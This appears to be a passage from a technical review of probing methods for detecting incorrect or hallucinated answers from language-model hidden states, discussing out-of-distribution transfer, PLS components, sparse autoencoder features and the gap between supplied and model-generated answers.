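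Results are mixed on whether hallucination detectors generalize. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every detector it tested did no better than chance on out-of-distribution data. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text also detected invented names and facts in other models' text. The paper concludes that the probes capture general signs of factuality, but they could also be detecting a writing style that the models share when they invent things.

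Using fewer directions can also improve or harm transfer to other datasets. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA with Qwen2-7B, its AUC on SciQ was 0.64 with five PLS components and 0.50 with all 3,584 coordinates. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, cutting the number of directions eliminated transfer to PopQA. Cho and colleagues had at most 1,280 training examples per dataset, so removing directions also removed a lot of noise. Bhandari and colleagues had less noise to remove because they trained on 643,000 examples, and they risked losing more signal because they discarded directions without looking at the labels.

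### Single features and single components

The label's directions can also be sought among individual features that people can name. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and many of these features correspond to recognisable topics or patterns. Cho and colleagues tested 24,576 such features at layer 6 of GPT-2. Only 307 correlated significantly with whether an answer was correct, and the strongest correlation was 0.24. Features for hedging language correlated with incorrect answers, while features for names, numbers and specific facts correlated with correct ones.

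A single feature therefore explained less than 6 percent of the variation in the label, while linear probes explained over 35 percent. Cho and colleagues conclude that correctness is spread over many features. That may be true, but the comparison favours the probe because it combines hundreds of coordinates. In GPT-2, probing also worked best at the last layer, five layers after the features they tested.

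Sparse features also can't correlate strongly with a common label. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and a feature is active on a share q of all answers but never on an incorrect one. Its correlation with correctness is then at most √(q/(1 − q)), which is 0.33 for a feature active on 10 percent of answers and 0.23 for one active on 5 percent. Of the features that Cho and colleagues tested, 89 percent were active between 1 and 10 percent of the time. A feature that perfectly identified one kind of correct answer would still have looked weak in this test. A fairer test would train a probe on small groups of features and count how many features it needs to predict correctness.

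The dictionary may also leave out relevant features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann point out that sparse autoencoders learn by minimising squared reconstruction error, which favours capturing high-variance features first. If correctness accounts for 1 percent of the variance, leaving it out adds at most 1 percent of the total variance to the error.

PLS components are no easier to name. The algorithm returns them in a definite order, but a classifier does equally well with any rotation of them. For example, a linear classifier can make the same predictions from s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ as from the first two scores, s₁ and s₂. The held-out AUC is therefore not evidence that s₁ or s₂ is a variable in the model. Cho and colleagues accept this and say that naming the directions would require a method that guarantees a unique answer.

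### Supplied answers and the model's own

Cho and colleagues' detector for Qwen2-7B had an AUC of 0.957 on supplied CommonsenseQA answers but 0.688 on the model's own. One likely reason is that a supplied wrong answer often differs from the one the model would have chosen, so a probe can succeed by detecting the mismatch. When the model picks the answer itself, there is usually no mismatch to detect, and its mistakes are ones it didn't recognise. In a separate test, Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether each supplied answer was correct. The model's probability of saying yes had an AUC of 0.925 on CommonsenseQA, slightly higher than the 0.914 of the class-mean rule on hidden states.

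This can't fully explain the result for the supplied answers in TruthfulQA, where the model's own judgement had an AUC of only 0.48 while the class-mean rule reached 0.93. The probe must depend on something the model's judgement doesn't reflect, such as knowledge the model fails to use or the wording of the answers.

Some of the drop on CommonsenseQA may also come from poor transfer, because Cho and colleagues fitted the detector to supplied answers and then applied it unchanged. Bhandari and colleagues avoided this problem by training probes on the models' own answers to 20,000 trivia questions. The probes still reached only 0.62 to 0.77 when separating correct from incorrect answers to new questions from the same dataset, which suggests that a model's own mistakes are harder to detect even with plenty of suitable training data.

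Free-form answers pose a further difficulty because they must first be labeled correct or incorrect. Cho and colleagues had Qwen2-7B answer 300 TruthfulQA questions and scored the answers with two automatic judges, one based on shared keywords and the other on Qwen2-7B itself. Their scores agreed so poorly that the researchers reported no AUC.
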